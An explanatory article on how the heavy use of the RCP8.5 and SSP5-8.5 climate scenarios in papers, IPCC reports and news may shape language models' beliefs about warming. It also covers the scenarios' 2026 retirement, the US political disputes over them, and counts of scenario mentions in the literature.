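# How overrepresented extreme scenarios in scientific and press text shape what language models believe

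## What are emissions scenarios and model beliefs?

An emissions scenario is a detailed hypothetical path of future greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists use it in climate models to estimate how much the planet would warm if the world followed that path. A model belief is a claim or probability that a language model outputs and uses consistently across differently worded questions and tasks.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include climate papers, official summaries and news. For over a decade, one scenario with very high emissions, RCP8.5, dominated research on future climate. In 2026 the scientists who design climate scenarios called emissions that high implausible. If a model treated how often RCP8.5 appears in its training text as a sign of how likely it is, the model would overestimate future warming.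 Whether models do this has to be tested, and climate is a good field for the test because its extreme scenarios have labels that researchers can count.

### From an emissions path to a temperature

Energy economists use integrated assessment models, which simulate population, economic growth, energy technology and land use together, to project a path of emissions up to 2100. Climate scientists then run these paths through their own models, which need so much computing power that they can run only a handful, as Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*. A few scenarios therefore represent a very wide range of possible futures.

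Land and ocean absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the rest stays in the air. In its 2021 report on physical science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the absorbed share of all emissions from 1850 to 2100 at 70% in its lowest-emissions scenario and 38% in its highest. The greenhouse gases that build up in the air trap extra energy. Scientists call this extra heating radiative forcing and express it in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, relative to pre-industrial conditions. A climate model then calculates how air, ocean and ice respond.

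Climate models differ in that response, so each scenario yields a range of temperatures. Much of the difference is in climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

Most of the model runs behind the IPCC's 2013 report used preset carbon dioxide concentrations rather than calculating them from emissions. The concentrations for 2100 were 421 parts per million in the lowest scenario and 936 in RCP8.5, compared with about 410 in the real atmosphere in 2019. Using preset concentrations made the models easier to compare but less realistic. Hausfather reports that when researchers used RCP8.5's emissions and had the models calculate the concentrations, carbon dioxide was 44 parts per million higher on average and the heating was closer to 8.75 watts per square metre than 8.5.

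RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway. The four RCPs are each named for their approximate heating in 2100. Their designers wanted pathways that spanned the published range and were far enough apart to give clearly different climates, and they did not give the four a common story about society. Only RCP8.5 came from a baseline run, meaning a future with no further climate policy, or "business as usual". This later contributed to a long dispute over whether anyone should have expected the future that RCP8.5 describes.

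The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, followed in 2017 and added the stories that the RCPs lacked. The five stories are numbered 1 to 5, and a label such as SSP5-8.5 gives the story's number followed by a level of heating. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 end at about the same level of heating, but RCP8.5 has a fast-growing population and a slow-growing economy, while SSP5-8.5 has a population that peaks around 2050 and a fast-growing economy. SSP5-8.5 also ends the century with about 20% more carbon dioxide emissions than RCP8.5 and less of the other greenhouse gases.

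The table gives the IPCC's central estimates for the last two decades of the century, 2081–2100, with ranges in brackets.

| Heating in 2100 (W/m²) | RCP | Warming above 1986–2005 (°C) | SSP successor or addition | Warming above 1850–1900 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | – | – | SSP1-1.9 | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) |
| 2.6 | RCP2.6 | 1.0 (0.3–1.7) | SSP1-2.6 | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| 4.5 | RCP4.5 | 1.8 (1.1–2.6) | SSP2-4.5 | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
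| 6.0 | RCP6.0 | 2.2 (1.4–3.1) | – | – |
| 7.0 | – | – | SSP3-7.0 | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| 8.5 | RCP8.5 | 3.7 (2.6–4.8) | SSP5-8.5 | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The RCP column measures warming from 1986–2005, and the SSP column measures it from 1850–1900. The world warmed by about 0.61 °C between those periods, so RCP8.5's 3.7 °C corresponds to roughly 4.3 °C above the earlier baseline, very close to the figure for SSP5-8.5. The IPCC warns that such a sum ignores possible model bias and natural variability. The bracketed ranges for the RCPs are "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%, while those for the SSPs are "very likely", or at least 90%. Anyone grading a chatbot's answer about warming has to check which baseline and range it uses before marking it wrong. The SSP set also includes a 6.0 pathway, which the IPCC left out of its five core scenarios.

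### How the IPCC turns papers into summaries

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it had 195 member countries in January 2024. The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists carry out the assessments in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC did not write the scenarios, which Science Feedback's 2026 fact-check *What is RCP8.5?* traces to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In this separate collaboration, climate modelling groups run the same experiments to compare results.

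Each working group's report has three layers. The chapters are the longest and assess individual papers. A Technical Summary condenses the chapters, and the Summary for Policymakers presents the headline findings in a few dozen pages. Readers can trace these findings back to the chapters. For example, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), from the 2021 physical science report, lists the supporting chapter sections in curly brackets after each finding. A Synthesis Report later brings together the three working groups' reports.

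Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting where the scientists who drafted the report can object to changes that the evidence does not support. They accept the chapters and the Technical Summary as a whole. Authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary or to make small editorial corrections (IPCC, 2024).

The summaries reach by far the most people. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of this final stage, describes them as the IPCC's most circulated products, with sentences and figures that are reused in ministers' speeches, media coverage and campaign groups' reports. The same finding can therefore appear in many texts, some worded much more carefully than others.

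### Conditional statements and forecasts

According to the 2021 summary, global sea level is likely to rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, relative to 1995–2014. Under SSP2-4.5, the intermediate scenario, the range is 0.44 to 0.76 metres. Both statements can be true at once because each describes what follows if emissions take a certain path. A forecast has no such condition and states what to expect.

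In *Annex I*, the glossary of the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report, Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues (2023) define a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, and add that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Under this definition, a scenario must be plausible but need not be likely. According to the World Bank's climate portal, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely".

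A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the condition. To get the chance of more than 4 °C of warming, one multiplies the chance of that warming within each scenario by the chance of the scenario itself, and adds up the products:

P(above 4 °C) = Σ P(above 4 °C | scenario) × P(scenario)

For the first factor, the IPCC's 2013 report judged warming above 4 °C "about as likely as not" under RCP8.5 and unlikely under the other three pathways. Take "about as likely as not" as one half. If RCP8.5 and futures like it had a one-in-ten chance, they would add 5 percentage points to the total. Treated as certain, they would make the total 50%. (Both weights are invented for the illustration, and four pathways do not really divide up all possible futures.)

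The physical science reports do not estimate how likely each emissions scenario is. In 2021 the working group wrote that the "feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios are not part of the assessment". Its probability terms apply only within a scenario. For example, the summary gives 3.3 to 5.7 °C as "very likely" under SSP5-8.5, which means that warming has a 90% probability of falling in that range if emissions follow that scenario. A careless paraphrase can easily turn this into "warming of up to 5.7 °C is very likely", which no IPCC author wrote. Writers in a hurry cut the condition because it is only a few words long and often the least interesting part of the sentence.

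### How a language model is built

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build it in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The pretraining corpus, from which the model first learns to predict words, typically contains trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code, news and scientific papers. For each position in a text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make that token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text). This rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Learning accurate facts about the world improves those predictions, and so does learning writers' habits, errors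 and preoccupations.

Midtraining is a late training stage that uses a smaller, higher-quality mix of data, to which developers often add more science, mathematics and code. Pretraining and midtraining produce a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role as an assistant. If it is given the opening of a campaign leaflet or a journal abstract, it will write more of the same kind of text.

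Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This changes the model's tone and helpfulness, and can also change what it asserts. For example, raters may prefer answers that hedge on a contested subject or defer to official bodies. An assistant's view of the climate therefore depends on post-training as well as on its corpus. Many assistants also search the web before they reply, and an answer copied from a retrieved page reveals little about what the model learned in training.

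### What it means to say that a model believes something

Here, "belief" is shorthand for a pattern in a model's behaviour, and perhaps in its internal workings, that researchers can test in four ways. The term does not imply consciousness.

The easiest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it. A researcher can word the question "How much will the world warm by 2100?" in twenty ways and check whether the answers agree. But the answers are limited evidence of belief, because a model can repeat a textbook sentence that has no influence on anything else it produces.

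Using a belief in related tasks is a more demanding test than stating it. Suppose a model answers "about 2.7 °C" when asked directly about warming, but takes its sea-level figures from SSP5-8.5 when asked to draft a flood plan for a port, even though the request doesn't mention scenarios. The plan then rests on an assumption that doesn't match the model's stated answer, and that assumption matters more to the port authority.

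Another sign that a model believes an answer is that it keeps the answer when challenged. A researcher can tell the model that it is mistaken, offer a counter-argument, or ask it to check its own reasoning. If the model abandons its answer at the first challenge, it barely believed it. Resistance alone proves little, however, because even a well-founded estimate should change in response to good evidence.

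The remaining test uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a sentence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true from false statements using these numbers, and then see whether it classifies a disputed claim as true or false. If the claim falls among facts that the model handles as ordinary knowledge, that supports calling it a belief. However, a probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples, such as a confident style. Experimenters have combined tests of these kinds to measure how firmly a model holds an implanted claim.

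None of the four should count familiarity with a scenario as belief that it is likely. A model that answers "4.4 °C" to a question about SSP5-8.5 is right. It is wrong if it offers 4.4 °C when nobody has named a scenario, or if it puts the chance of such warming far above what specialists would.

### The chain from scenario to answer

If heavy use of RCP8.5 has affected what models believe, the influence had to pass through a series of hands:

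1. Researchers choose which scenarios to run.
2. They publish papers on the results.
3. Authors of summaries, journalists and campaigners select from those papers and reword them.
4. AI developers gather the papers, summaries and articles into a training corpus, filtering and reweighting as they go.
5. Training converts the corpus into a model's judgements.

Scenario skew, the distortion at the start of the chain, is a gap between a scenario's share of the text and its assessed likelihood. Measuring it requires a reference distribution, which is a set of scenario likelihoods to compare the text against. The IPCC's physical science reports give no likelihoods for scenarios, so these have to come from another source. A different distortion, severity shift, can enter at the third step, when someone summarises or reports a source and moves towards the more severe end of its reported range. This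 can happen even when the underlying papers treat every scenario evenly.

A skew at one stage may not carry over to the next. Scientists may run RCP8.5 constantly but always label it a high-end case. The IPCC's 2021 warming table gives each scenario one row, however many papers use it, but a newspaper can undo that balance by printing only the row for the highest-emissions scenario. Developers may remove duplicate articles from the training data or give journals extra weight. In training, a few explicit statements that RCP8.5 is implausible might outweigh thousands of uncritical mentions, or might make no difference. Post-training can then reduce or amplify any skew that remains.

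Each link therefore needs its own evidence. A count of papers that use RCP8.5 does not show what any model believes, and an experiment in which a model absorbs false documents does not show how slanted real corpora are. A chatbot that overstates warming may have learned to do so from its training text, or equally from post-training in which raters favored grave answers to serious questions.

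## Why was the highest-emissions scenario treated as the default future, then dropped?

### A high-end case from a coal boom

RCP8.5 began as a summary of scenarios that other researchers had published. It has more heating in 2100 than about nine in ten of the no-climate-policy scenarios in the literature as of September 2007, according to *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026), a submission to the US government by a climate scientist at Rutgers University. That ranking does not give RCP8.5 a one-in-ten chance of coming true, because it weights every published scenario equally and modellers choose scenarios for many reasons besides likelihood.

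Coal drives emissions in RCP8.5, which would require the world to increase its coal use about five-fold by the end of the century, according to a 2017 critique cited in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. From 2017, that means growth of just under 2% a year for 83 years. Such growth looked modest when the scenario appeared in 2011. Global coal use had risen by nearly 50% in the previous decade, or about 4% a year, and carbon dioxide emissions by 30%, while cleaner alternatives were still expensive in most countries. It was harder to believe that coal use would keep growing for the rest of the century.

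RCP8.5 came to be called "business as usual" partly because it was a baseline. Energy modellers need a baseline to measure policies against, but most other readers take the word to mean what will happen if nobody intervenes. RCP8.5 was also the only baseline among the four RCPs, so researchers who wanted to compare worlds with and without climate policy had to use it. Even the 2011 paper by Keywan Riahi and colleagues that introduced the scenario called it "business as usual". Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch scientist who has led much of the work on emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was "incorrect" to present RCP8.5 this way, and that it had "never been a likely outcome".

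Until the early 2010s, the data seemed to support the label, because emissions roughly followed RCP8.5. Their growth then flattened, and over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

### The argument among researchers

In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017), Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi challenged the assumption that mining companies would keep learning to extract poorer deposits at an acceptable price. Scenario modellers had relied on this assumption to count vast amounts of coal in the ground as future fuel. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that it did not fit the historical record, in which estimates of recoverable coal had shrunk over time. They called the coal expansion in RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely" and argued that researchers should stop giving the scenario priority.

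Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made a narrower complaint in a 2020 *Nature* commentary. They accepted RCP8.5 as a worst case but objected to its use as the most likely outcome, because existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. They also asked researchers who study climate impacts to include more plausible scenarios. Hausfather later quoted that request in Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*.

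In the same year Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Warming depends mainly on the running total of carbon dioxide emissions. The three researchers found that the real total since 2005 was within 1% of RCP8.5's, and judged that RCP8.5 was also the best match for the total expected by mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the totals matched because high emissions from land use, such as deforestation, made up for fossil fuel emissions that were lower than the scenario's.

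Schwalm and colleagues had a fair point about the near term. The scenarios differ much less in 2040 than in 2090, so using RCP8.5 has little downside for a planner who cares about the next twenty years. But fifteen years of cumulative emissions are weak evidence about 2100, because the total can stay close to RCP8.5 for years after annual emissions have turned towards a lower path, which is roughly what happened.

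Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie turned from the scenario to the people using it. In *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021), they described its hold over research as a failure of science to correct itself. They singled out studies that treated the difference between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway as the benefit of climate policy. Because different teams had built the pathways with different populations and economies, such a comparison also counts the effects of different societies. (How many papers relied on RCP8.5 is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

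The scenario also stayed in use partly because climate modelling is slow. In the last round, turning the energy models' output into final climate model runs took from 2015 to 2020. Researchers studying floods, harvests or health had to wait for those runs and then adjust them for local use. They could therefore publish a new study using a scenario that energy specialists had doubted for years, simply because it was the newest data available.

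### What the 2026 paper ruled out

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) formally retired SSP5-8.5 on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*. The paper sets out the emissions scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate modelling. They wrote that the high emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. They cited the 2020 commentary by Hausfather and Peters in support, so they were officially accepting a criticism that specialists already knew well.

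They call a scenario "plausible" if it has a non-negligible likelihood. They describe this as a subjective judgement and assign no probabilities. They think the probabilistic emissions projections produced by other researchers depend on choices that the field does not widely share. They also concede that the real future might fall outside the range of their scenarios.

The new set has seven scenarios, named for their emissions, and no baseline. The High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" in a world that rolls back its climate policies, with resurgent nationalism, weak international cooperation and slow progress in clean technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues say High is not business as usual, and they expect researchers to judge it less likely than the scenarios in the middle of the range. The Medium scenario keeps the policies in force in 2025 unchanged and leaves out pledges that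 no policy backs up. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn against treating Medium as the most likely future.

The team published the emissions data on 1 September 2026. On the same day, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated the warming with FaIR, a simple climate model that approximates larger ones in much less time. He ran the new scenarios and, for comparison, the older ones through 841 versions of FaIR, each with a different but realistic response to greenhouse gases.

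| Scenario | CO₂ emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | CO₂ per year in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 (°C above 1850–1900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | about 7,600 | 126 | 4.7 |
| SSP3-7.0 | 5,140 | – | 3.7 |
| CMIP7 High | 3,820 | 55 | 3.3 |
| CMIP7 Medium | 2,814 | 34 | 2.9 |
| CMIP7 Very Low | 310 | −6 | 1.6 |

These figures are for the year 2100, so they are somewhat higher than the IPCC's averages for 2081–2100. The 5–95% range is 2.6 to 4.4 °C for High and 2.2 to 3.9 °C for Medium. The medians are 0.4 °C apart, while each range spans about 1.7 °C, so uncertainty about how the climate responds is much larger than the difference in warming between keeping today's policies and rolling them back. The full climate models may give different results.

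Before this revision, the top of the range had barely changed in two decades. When Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each earlier generation through the same simple model, he got 4.6 °C for the one published in 2000, 4.9 °C for RCP8.5 and 4.6 °C for SSP5-8.5. The SSP5-8.5 figure differs slightly from the one in the table because it comes from a separate comparison. People and language models that learned about climate change from the papers of those years encountered nearly the same worst case throughout.

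The low end of the range also changed, because many of the old low-emission scenarios assumed cuts after 2020 that did not happen. Even the new Very Low scenario peaks at around 1.8 °C of warming before falling back towards 1.5 °C.

### Never likely, or made implausible?

Scientists who worked on the scenarios describe the history of RCP8.5 differently. Van Vuuren says it was never likely. Chris Smith, one of his co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that in 2010 it "wasn't an implausible future" and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by bending the curve of emissions. These statements are compatible. An outcome with a one-in-twenty chance, for example, is unlikely but plausible, and later events could make it implausible by reducing that chance to one in two hundred.

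Pielke goes further and faults the scenario's original assumptions. *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) traces the criticism to a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel, who pointed out that the carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since 1900 without any climate policy. RCP8.5 assumed a century of growing reliance on coal, which would reverse that trend. This was a good reason to doubt RCP8.5 from the start, but it is weaker as proof that nobody could reasonably have considered it, because coal use had grown by half in the decade before the scenario appeared.

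Hausfather estimates that SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7 °C warmer in 2100 than the path implied by current policies. He attributes about 0.7 °C of this gap, or roughly 40%, to progress in reducing emissions through cheap clean energy and climate policy. He attributes the rest to the fact that the old scenario, which was misread as the default future, was never particularly likely. This is a reason to be cautious about headlines that present the whole revision as either a policy success or an admission of error.

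Specialists agree much more on the extreme scenario than on the central estimate of warming. Kopp cites probabilistic projections from the research organisation Resources for the Future, which put median heating in 2100 at 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1 and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. For warming under current trends in policy and technology, he cites the research firm Rhodium, whose 2025 outlook has a median of 2.8 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 3.9 °C. Pielke's *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026) gives a lower median of 2.1 °C, using only scenarios that agree with recent emissions and near-term energy projections. None of these scenarios has a median above 3 °C, so his filter would exclude the new High scenario.

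Either Pielke's or Rhodium's estimates could serve as the reference distribution that any measurement of scenario skew requires, and the choice affects the result. A language model's answer of 2.5 °C would look too high against Pielke's median but too low against Rhodium's, while an answer of 4.5 °C would look too high against both.

The new scenarios can be misread in the same way as the old. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke objects to a *New York Times* opinion piece of 22 September 2026 in which David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather called the CMIP7 results "forecasts". His objection is correct, and Hausfather knew the distinction well, having warned readers in his own explainer three weeks earlier against treating the Medium scenario as a forecast.

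### What very high emissions are still good for

Scientists may still have reason to use a scenario in experiments after it has been retired as a guide to future emissions. Temperature and rainfall vary from year to year without any human influence, and this natural variability can hide the effect of greenhouse gases. Strong heating makes the effect larger while the variability stays about the same, so modellers can detect relationships that would be hard to see in a milder scenario, as The New Republic reported from interviews with scientists. Modellers could instead run a milder scenario many times and average the results. But random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an effect half as large needs four times as many runs, which takes a lot of computing time on large climate models.

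Kopp gives another reason. Scientists often study what happens at a given level of warming, such as 3 °C or 4 °C, whichever emissions path leads there. Under moderate emissions, only the most sensitive climate models reach 4 °C by 2100. Under very high emissions, more models do, so the results depend less on a few unusual ones. Economists estimating how damage grows with temperature also need data from high temperatures.

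Carbon-cycle feedbacks make high warming harder to rule out. Warming can thaw permafrost or kill forests, which then release more carbon. Many climate models omit these processes or represent them only partly, so a given amount of human emissions could cause more warming than the standard calculation implies. For CMIP7, van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to start from emissions and have the models calculate the carbon dioxide in the air, so the results include more of this uncertainty. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from IAMC, the consortium of energy modelling teams behind the new scenarios, notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

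In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, estimated how much warming intermediate emissions (SSP2-4.5) could cause. He used 841 versions of the FaIR climate model and found that 0.5% of the runs with these emissions ended the century warmer than the median run of the highest-emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5 (around 4 °C). He concludes that the temperatures in RCP8.5 studies are plausible even though the emissions are not.

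The result shows only that a planner cannot rule out 4 °C. It rests on about four of 841 runs and compares them with the middle of the SSP5-8.5 range, so it does not support the hotter half of the SSP5-8.5 results. For many purposes the new High scenario could serve instead, since its range reaches 4.4 °C without emissions that its designers consider implausible.

Dessler himself raises the alternative of studying the worst case with high-sensitivity climate models and moderate emissions, but says the literature on this is sparse compared with that on RCP8.5. That is a reasonable excuse for an assessment that has to work from published papers. It also means that the imbalance in past research carries over into new summaries, even when their writers understand the scenario well.

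### How the US government used the argument

Federal officials' complaints about the scenario predate the 2026 paper. When the first Trump administration released the Fourth National Climate Assessment in 2018, it asserted that the report relied on an "extreme" scenario (Thomas and Schwarber, 2018, *Trump Administration Takes Aim at National Climate Assessment*). Congress requires these assessments, which federal and local officials use to plan for climate change.

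In May 2025, President Trump's executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 among examples of misleading science under the previous administration. According to the order, the scenario rests on "highly unlikely assumptions", such as coal use that exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves, and scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had indeed given that warning, in much the same words. The argument about reserves is weaker, because reserves include only the known deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their new High scenario also assumes burning considerably more fossil fuel than all estimated reserves, but they still consider it plausible because higher prices or better technology could make other deposits worth extracting.

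On 29 July 2025, the Energy Department released a report in which its five-member Climate Working Group argued that oversensitive climate models and implausible emissions scenarios together exaggerate future warming. In *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, a group of scientists led by Dessler and Kopp (2025) responded that the report failed to represent the evidence for human-caused climate change and its dangers. The objection to RCP8.5 was among the stronger parts of the government's case, but it concerns only how much people will emit, not how strongly the climate responds to those emissions.

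A week after the report came out, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on television that the administration was revising past editions of the National Climate Assessment, according to AFP's *US to rewrite its past national climate reports* (2025). The draft proposal *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* went further, arguing that the 2023 edition violated the executive order and that the government must replace it.

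On 16 May 2026, President Trump responded to the scenario's retirement with a post that began "GOOD RIDDANCE!". He wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and the White House amplified the post, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. McSweeney and colleagues found several errors in it. The IPCC, presumably the committee he meant, neither designed RCP8.5 nor retired it, and had published nothing that called any scenario wrong. The CMIP7 authors had judged which emissions are still plausible, but had not found a fault in the calculation of how much warming those emissions would cause.

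On 25 August 2026 the US Global Change Research Program, which produces the assessments and is part of the White House science office, proposed amending the 2023 edition. The amendment covers RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and an older high-emissions scenario, SRES A2 (Climate.us, *Climate experts respond to the government's plan*, 2026). It would tell agencies not to treat these scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant" (quoted in Frazin, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, 2026).

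The programme's director, Matthew Wielicki, made the case for the change in an interview with the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, published as *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*. He said scientists had meant the high scenarios as stress tests, but "somehow, over time, they became kind of the business as usual idea". He also said that many chapters of the assessment rely on these scenarios for much of their material on impacts.

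Dessler checked every mention of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in the assessment and found 113, in 98 passages. Of these passages, 84 describe the scenario as "very high", six describe it as "high", and eight do not describe it. None calls it business as usual. His count refutes the charge that the assessment mislabels the scenario. It does not answer Wielicki's other charge, because a chapter can label RCP8.5 correctly each time and still draw most of its evidence on impacts from that scenario.

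Kopp agrees with the government that RCP8.5 is not a central or expected future. But he disputes its claim that the scenario is not "policy-relevant", because people who design flood defences and emergency plans routinely consider outcomes they do not expect. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) points out that the government proposed no caveat for the assessment's lowest-emissions scenario, although it is even less likely than the highest according to the projections Kopp cites.

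A coalition of state attorneys general complained that the government did not identify who had written or reviewed the amendment, allowed 15 days for comments on changes to a 2,000-page report, and said it would not reply to the comments (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, 2026). They also saw signs that someone had used AI to develop the document. Kopp asked the government to withdraw the proposal and leave the question to the scientists writing the sixth assessment, but the administration had dismissed the staff drafting that report in April 2025.

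## Do scientific papers overrepresent extreme scenarios?

Papers name RCP8.5 more often than any other pathway, and its share of mentions is several times the probability of such a future in recent projections. But IPCC reports mention 1.5 °C and 2 °C far more often than 3 °C or 4 °C, which suggests that they underrepresent extreme warming. Whether either count shows a skew depends on the baseline used for comparison.

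### Counting scenario names

In 2021, Pielke, who studies science policy, searched Google Scholar for each scenario's name. The table shows how many items he found and each scenario's share of the mentions in its own set.

| Heating in 2100 (W/m²) | RCP items | Share of RCP mentions | SSP items | Share of SSP mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 5,850 | 39% | 761 | 35% |
| 7.0 | – | – | 337 | 16% |
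| 6.0 | 1,540 | 10% | – | – |
| 4.5 | 4,460 | 30% | 585 | 27% |
| 2.6 | 3,120 | 21% | 474 | 22% |

Equal attention to the four RCPs would have given each 25% of the mentions. RCP8.5 had about one and a half times that share, and RCP6.0 had less than half of it. Part of the reason is study design. According to the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*, most studies of climate effects compare a high-emissions future with a low one. That design favours both ends of the range over the middle.

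The total grew from almost 17,000 studies in 2020 to more than 45,000 by 2024, with about 25 new ones a day (Pielke, *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*, 2024). By May 2026, the rate was about 30 a day for RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 together (Pielke, *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, 2026).

These rates are rough and not entirely consistent. Pielke also counts about 7,500 articles containing RCP8.5 since the start of 2025, or 15 a day, compared with 16 a day in his 2021 search. If the searches are comparable, use of the older name, RCP8.5, has levelled off and most of the growth has come from SSP5-8.5.

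A rising count also doesn't mean a rising share, because the whole field is growing. The IPCC puts the climate literature at roughly 50,000 papers and studies a year. Thirty papers a day is about 11,000 a year, or a little over a fifth of that total. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of document, but most climate papers probably never mention the highest scenario.

### What a mention can mean

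The 2021 search returned 14,970 RCP mentions, 5,850 of them for RCP8.5, but one paper may mention several pathways. The share of papers that mention RCP8.5 could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if every mention came from a different paper, to 100%, if every paper that mentioned a milder pathway also mentioned RCP8.5. Even a share of 100% would not necessarily be a problem, because a field in which every study ran all four pathways would reach it while treating them equally.

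Surveys in which researchers examine the papers are more informative. *Climate change scenarios in fisheries and aquatic conservation research* (2023) covers papers published in nine major journals between 2015 and 2022. More than 90% of them used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, though most did not explicitly treat these scenarios as business as usual, according to ICES, the marine science organisation whose journal published the survey. Use of the 4.5 pathways has increased since 2020, when the dispute over RCP8.5 became prominent.

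So most fisheries researchers avoided the mistake that critics complain about most. But "not explicitly" also covers papers that give no reason for their choice of scenario, which leaves readers to guess how likely the results are. The survey recommends that researchers state how plausible they intend a scenario to be and remember that the media tend to sensationalise.

Researchers in other fields use scenarios differently. Klepac, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 511 papers for *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, of which 435 used models. At most 174 of the 511, about a third, compared scenarios of different severity. Some of the others studied past changes in climate, so not all of them relied on a single scenario. In insurance, about half of the papers covered by *The state of the art and future of climate risk insurance modeling* looked at future risk. Insurance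 researchers can use a low and a high RCP as lower and upper bounds, which is a reasonable use of a worst case, but several papers used only one scenario.

Counts of papers that mention RCP8.5 include some that criticize it, such as Pielke's own work and the commentary in which Hausfather and Peters objected to its use as a default. Searches can also miss papers. Pielke reports that dozens of studies combine SSP3, which describes a poor, divided world, with 8.5 watts per square meter of heating, a pairing that the SSPs' developers had flagged as implausible. A search for the standard labels might not find these studies.

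Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, compare the field to a mistake in breast cancer research. Almost 900 papers used a line of cells that turned out to be skin cancer, and nearly 250 of them appeared after other researchers had identified the error in 2007. The comparison illustrates how a research practice can persist after its flaws are known, but it describes the error itself less well. A study of the wrong cells is wrong about its subject, whereas a finding about harvests under RCP8.5 can be correct about what would happen if that scenario occurred. Counting mentions of RCP8.5 doesn't show which papers made clear that their findings depend on the scenario.

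### Counting temperatures instead

IPCC reports also mention RCP8.5 often. According to Pielke, it accounted for about a third of RCP references in the 2013–14 assessment and nearly 60% in the 2019 special report on the ocean and ice. In *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, Pielke found that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up more than 40% of scenario mentions in the 2021 physical science report, compared with about 30% in 2013. He points out that the 2021 report describes the likelihood of high-emissions scenarios as low, even though the IPCC declined to assess scenario likelihoods in general. The IPCC's share is close to the 39% in Google Scholar, as one might expect, since the IPCC summarises published papers.

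Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from many of the same reports. They counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the three working group reports of 2013–14 and the three special reports of 2018–19. They then compared the counts with estimates of how likely each level of warming is at a given concentration of greenhouse gases, taken from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

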